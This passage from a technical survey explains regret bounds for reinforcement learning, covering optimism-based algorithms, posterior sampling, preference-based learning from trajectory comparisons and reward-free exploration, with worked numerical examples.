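The example also shows where √T comes from. Let g = 0.9 − w be the amount by which w falls short of the threshold. The agent needs about 7/g² stays to rule out staying, and each loses g on average, so the total loss is about 7/g. It also can't exceed 10,000g, the loss from staying in all 1,000 episodes. The loss is largest when these two amounts are equal, at g = 0.026, where it is about 265 = √(7 × 10,000). It is smaller for larger gaps because the agent rules out staying sooner, and for smaller gaps because each stay loses less.

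### The price of unknown transitions

Most published regret bounds allow the transition probabilities to be unknown as well, and this accounts for most of the regret in them. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCRL2, which aims for the highest long-run average reward and works as follows:

1. Compute a confidence interval for every reward, of half-width √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2n)) at time t. The factor 7 makes the intervals valid at all times without fixing T in advance.
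2. Compute a confidence region for the next-state distribution of every pair. It allows a total absolute error of √(14S ln(2At/δ)/n).
3. Run extended value iteration. Each backup uses the highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as plausible towards the next state with the highest value, taking it from the states with the lowest values.
4. Follow the resulting policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, then start again.

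With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)),

where the diameter D is the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the fastest route, for the worst pair of states. No algorithm can guarantee less than 0.015·√(DSAT), so the upper bound is too high by a factor of at most about √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms. Without restarts the running example has an infinite diameter, because no policy leads from s1 back to s0, and the theorem doesn't apply.

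Jaksch and colleagues bound the two sources of error separately. Unknown rewards contribute a term of order √(SAT), as in the derivation above. Unknown transitions contribute one of order DS√(AT), which is larger by a factor of D√S, or 200 with 100 states and a diameter of 20. The transition term is larger because an error in a transition probability can send the agent to a state from which it needs D steps to recover, while an error in a reward affects only the step on which it is collected.

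The constants make the bound uninformative for small problems. With S = 10, A = 2, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until T reaches about 530 million steps.

Azar and colleagues reduced the regret due to unknown transitions with UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Value iteration uses the next-state distribution only to compute the expected optimal value of the next state, so UCBVI needs an accurate estimate of that expectation, not of the whole distribution. The expectation lies between 0 and H in an episode of H steps, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a bonus of order H/√n for the transitions. This is H times the bonus for an unknown reward, but it avoids the factor of √S in UCRL2's confidence region. Before each episode, UCBVI adds the bonus, runs value iteration backwards from the last step, and caps all values at H. It can instead recompute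 the plan only after enough new observations, about SA times in total up to logarithmic factors, without changing the order of the regret.

This version has regret of order H√(SAT). A second version replaces H in the bonus with the estimated spread of the next state's value. Its regret is of order √(HSAT) once T is large, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. Azar and colleagues assume known rewards but say that unknown ones pose "no real difficulty". This is because b(n) is small compared with the first version's bonus.

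Recent work concerns the remaining constants and logarithms. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) proves a bound for the first version that lowers the constant of the lower-order term from 250 to about 7 but raises the constant of the leading term from 20 to 27. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) argues that algorithms of this kind can't reach the exact lower bound on expected regret because their bonuses contain a logarithm of the total number of episodes from the start, which makes them larger than necessary. The extra logarithm in the regret therefore comes from the algorithm, and a better proof would not remove it.

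### Planning for one sampled reward

Posterior sampling explores without a bonus. The agent keeps a belief about the MDP and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one reward function at random from the belief (and transition probabilities, if they are unknown).
2. Run value iteration as if the draw were the truth.
3. Follow the resulting policy for one episode.
4. Update the belief with the observed rewards and transitions.

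Suppose w is known to be 0.6 and r3 is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Under the mean reward, going is worth 0.9, so a planner that uses the mean stays forever and loses 0.3 per episode on average. Posterior sampling draws r3 = 1 in one episode out of ten, goes, and learns the value of r3. If r3 is 1, it loses 3 per episode for an average of nine episodes before it first goes. If r3 is 0, it eventually loses 6 the one time it goes. Its expected regret is therefore at most 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.1, however many episodes follow. Exact planning over beliefs would go in the first episode if enough episodes remained, with an expected loss of 5.4, but it is rarely feasible.

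Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first regret bound for this method, which Malcolm Strens had proposed in 2000. Their proof starts from the fact that, given everything observed so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same distribution. The expected optimal value is therefore the same in both, and the expected regret in an episode equals

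E[ value of πₖ in the sampled MDP − value of πₖ in the true MDP ].

The expression no longer contains the unknown optimal policy. The remaining terms depend on estimation errors along the path the agent actually takes, and these errors shrink with the number of visits, as they do under optimism. The resulting bound on expected regret is of order HS√(AT log(SAT)).

This is Bayesian regret, an average over MDPs drawn from the prior. The agent may do much worse in a particular MDP that has low prior probability. Osband and colleagues show that for any set of MDPs with positive prior probability, regret divided by T^α still tends to zero in probability for every α above 1/2. But the theorem gives no guarantee if the prior excludes the true MDP.

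*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) improved the order to H√(SAT), but its proof requires independent priors. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) removed this requirement. For problems whose rewards and transitions can change from step to step, it proves Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K) under any prior, which is the best possible order up to logarithmic factors. Allowing dependent priors matters whenever states share a reward parameter. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, one scratched floor changes the belief about the reward in every other corridor where the robot might scratch the floor.

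Goo and Hong also separate the regret due to unknown rewards from the regret due to unknown transitions. Unknown rewards contribute H√(SAK), which is smaller than the transition part by a factor of √H. Their bound has an additional term of order S²AH², so the leading term dominates only after about S³AH episodes, ignoring logarithms. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, that is 100,000 episodes. They assume that the agent can sample exactly from its belief and solve each sampled MDP exactly.

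In simulations, posterior sampling did far better than its bounds suggest. Osband and colleagues compared it with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent can drift left for a small reward or swim against the current for a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, posterior sampling had a regret of 69 and UCRL2 had a regret of 1,260. In random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the figures were 10,400 and 59,200. RiverSwim is the cleaner comparison, because UCRL2's regret in the random MDPs averages almost six per step, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as both theorems assume.

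### Comparing whole trajectories

People often find it easier to judge a whole run than to score each action. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) combines posterior sampling with such preferences. In each round the agent draws two MDPs from its belief, finds the best policy for each by value iteration, and runs both policies. A person then says which trajectory was better. Interactive value iteration also asks for comparisons, but it computes the bundles to be compared from a known MDP. Here the agent has to produce both trajectories by acting.

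The answer concerns two whole trajectories, so the agent has to work out which actions deserve the credit. Let x be the number of visits to each state-action pair in the second trajectory minus the number in the first, and let y be 1/2 if the person prefers the second and −1/2 otherwise. Novoseller and colleagues estimate the rewards by regularised linear regression,

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, with M = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

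where I is the identity matrix and λ is at least 1. They then draw the two reward functions from a normal distribution around r̂ whose covariance is proportional to M⁻¹.

In the running example, suppose the first trajectory always stays and the second goes at once. Then x = (1, −10, 9) for the rewards (r1, r2, r3). If the person prefers going, the first estimate with λ = 1 is about (0.003, −0.027, 0.025), so the regression spreads the credit in proportion to the difference in visits. The person is judging whether 10·r2 exceeds r1 + 9·r3, which is the comparison that interactive value iteration needed but did not request. If both policies stay, x is zero and the agent learns nothing about the reward, but still loses 3 in each trajectory.

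The regret proof assumes the following:

- A trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps, so their order doesn't matter.
- The probability of preferring a trajectory is 1/2 plus a constant times its lead in total reward.
- The errors in the answers average out to zero, and the agent knows an upper limit on the size of the reward vector.

The linear formula implies very noisy answers. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so if total rewards can differ by up to 10, the constant can be at most 0.05. With w = 0.6, going is better by 3, but the person then prefers it only 65% of the time. The majority of 29 such answers is right about 95% of the time, whereas a single answer would be enough from a person who never made mistakes.

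With high probability, the Bayesian regret is asymptotically of order S√(2AT log A). T counts the steps of both trajectories, and both contribute to the regret. With h steps per trajectory, the agent receives T/(2h) comparisons, which add nothing to the regret themselves. If the user charged for each answer, the agent would therefore need a different objective.

The bound is only asymptotic because the proof uses the limit in which the agent has learned the transitions. If the transitions are known and the first policy always comes from the same distribution, the regret of the second policy is at most S√(AT log A/2) for any finite T. The final theorem still takes a limit because both policies keep changing in the real algorithm.

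Novoseller and colleagues tested the method with simulated preferences on RiverSwim, random MDPs and a task in which a weak car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with posterior sampling that had access to the numerical rewards. Versions that used Gaussian processes often did best, although there was no complete regret proof for them. On RiverSwim, most versions learned better from slightly noisy preferences than from nearly perfect ones, because noise helped the agent leave the small reward on the left.

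### Finite-time bounds and imperfect preferences

Later algorithms have regret bounds that hold for finite T. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves one for an algorithm with randomised exploration and compares it with earlier results for problems described by d features. Chen and colleagues (2022) obtained a bound of order d√(HT) by assuming a linear preference model. Wu and Sun (2023) obtained one of order d³√(κT). The 2025 bound also contains the factor √κ.

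The number κ measures how flat the preference curve can get. In the Bradley-Terry model, the curve flattens as one trajectory's lead over the other grows, because the person almost always gives the same answer whether the lead is 9 or 10. The answers then contain little information about the size of the lead. If κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope, leads of up to 10 with precision c = 1 give κ ≈ 22,000, and √κ multiplies the regret bound by almost 150. A linear model avoids this factor only by assuming that the curve never flattens.

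The answers may also come from several people, none of whom shares exactly the preferences the agent should serve. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies M such sources over K episodes and assumes their cumulative deviation from the true preferences is at most ω. It proves upper and lower bounds on regret that scale in the same way with K, M and ω. The agent compares its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, such as a controller the operator has already approved. The analysis allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, so it covers a customer who minds three late parcels in a row. But the agent must know the function that turns reward differences into answer probabilities.

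Two other analyses start from previously collected comparisons. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds simple regret, the loss of the final policy, for an agent that has an offline set of comparisons. It models the person who made the comparisons as knowing the true reward only approximately.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers learning without any further exploration. Let g be the error of the fitted reward, added up over a trajectory. When the agent compares a new policy π with the policy that produced the data, the reward error distorts the comparison by at most

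√( H · C(π) · Var(g) ),

where the variance is over the recorded trajectories and C(π) measures how well they cover the states and actions that π visits. An equal error in every trajectory has no variance and does no harm. But if the records contain only episodes of staying, they don't cover going at all, and the bound gives no guarantee for it. This is the problem of the stuck agent again, except that an agent with a fixed data set can't solve it by exploring.

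### Exploring before there is a reward

Reward-free exploration separates learning from planning completely. In the setting of Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent first explores an unknown MDP without seeing any rewards. Afterwards someone specifies a reward function, and the agent has to find a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. The exploration phase works as follows:

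1. For each state and each step of the episode, invent a reward that is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise.
2. Use an optimistic learning algorithm to find policies that collect this reward, in other words policies that reach the state. On arrival, choose actions uniformly at random.
3. Collect episodes by following randomly chosen policies from this list, and estimate the transition probabilities from them.

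For any reward that arrives later, the agent runs value iteration with the estimated transitions.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can't learn about them, but they hardly affect the expected reward. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such state-step pairs, and reaching one can change the total reward by at most H, so ignoring them all adds at most ε/2 to the error.

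The agent needs at most order H⁵S²A/ε² episodes to reach a loss of order ε, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than order H²S²A/ε². If the agent knows the reward in advance, order H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. The additional factor of S arises because the agent must prepare for any reward. For one reward, it needs only the expected optimal value of the next state, but an arbitrary later reward can make any group of next states valuable, so the agent has to know the whole distribution over next states.

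If the later reward must come from a fixed list of N candidates, most of these extra samples are unnecessary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues whose sample complexity grows only logarithmically with N. The table omits powers of H because these papers scale the rewards differently.

| What the agent must prepare for | Order of episodes needed | Relative cost for S = 100 |
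|---|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | SA/ε² | 1 |
| Any of N = 1,000 listed rewards | SA·log N/ε² | about 7 |
| Any reward at all | S²A/ε² | 100 |

Even the factor S is specific to tables with an entry for every state. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) study linear MDPs, in which d known features determine both rewards and transitions. They give a reward-free algorithm that needs order d²H⁵/ε² episodes and prove that even an agent that sees the reward needs order d²H²/ε². The dependence on d is the same with and without the reward, but the two bounds still differ by a factor of H³.

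These results count against interleaving when people keep revising the reward. An agent that explores for one reward at a time may need new data after each revision, while a reward-free data set remains valid for any number of revisions, including ones made in response to earlier plans. By the rates in the table, exploring once for all rewards takes less data than exploring for each one separately when there are more than about S rewards. Jin and colleagues add that learning the reward is typically not the statistical bottleneck, since an agent that has visited every relevant action often enough to learn its transitions has also seen its reward often enough.

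That last argument assumes that each visit reveals the reward. If the reward comes from a person's answers, visits alone don't provide it. And if the transitions are already known, as in most of the methods so far, the agent has nothing left to learn in the exploration phase. Exploring first therefore makes the most sense when the agent doesn't yet know its environment and doesn't have to account for what it loses while exploring. The sample counts leave out those losses, such as the damage a robot does if it scratches floors during the exploration phase.

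### Several rewards at once

An agent may also have to serve several rewards in turn, such as speed for one customer and care for the next. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives a lower bound on regret for this case. It constructs MDPs in which K preferences alternate over T episodes. The agent's first action must take it to the part of the MDP that suits the current preference, where it must learn which of two actions is better.

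What the agent learns for one preference doesn't help with the others, so it faces K separate learning problems with about T/K episodes each. In a choice between two unknown actions, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of attempts. Total regret over the K problems is therefore at least order √(KT), compared with √T for a single preference. With 100 preferences, this bound is ten times as large for the same number of episodes. The construction makes the preferences as unrelated as possible. When they are different weightings of the same few features, each observed feature reward helps with all of them, and the lower bound need not apply.
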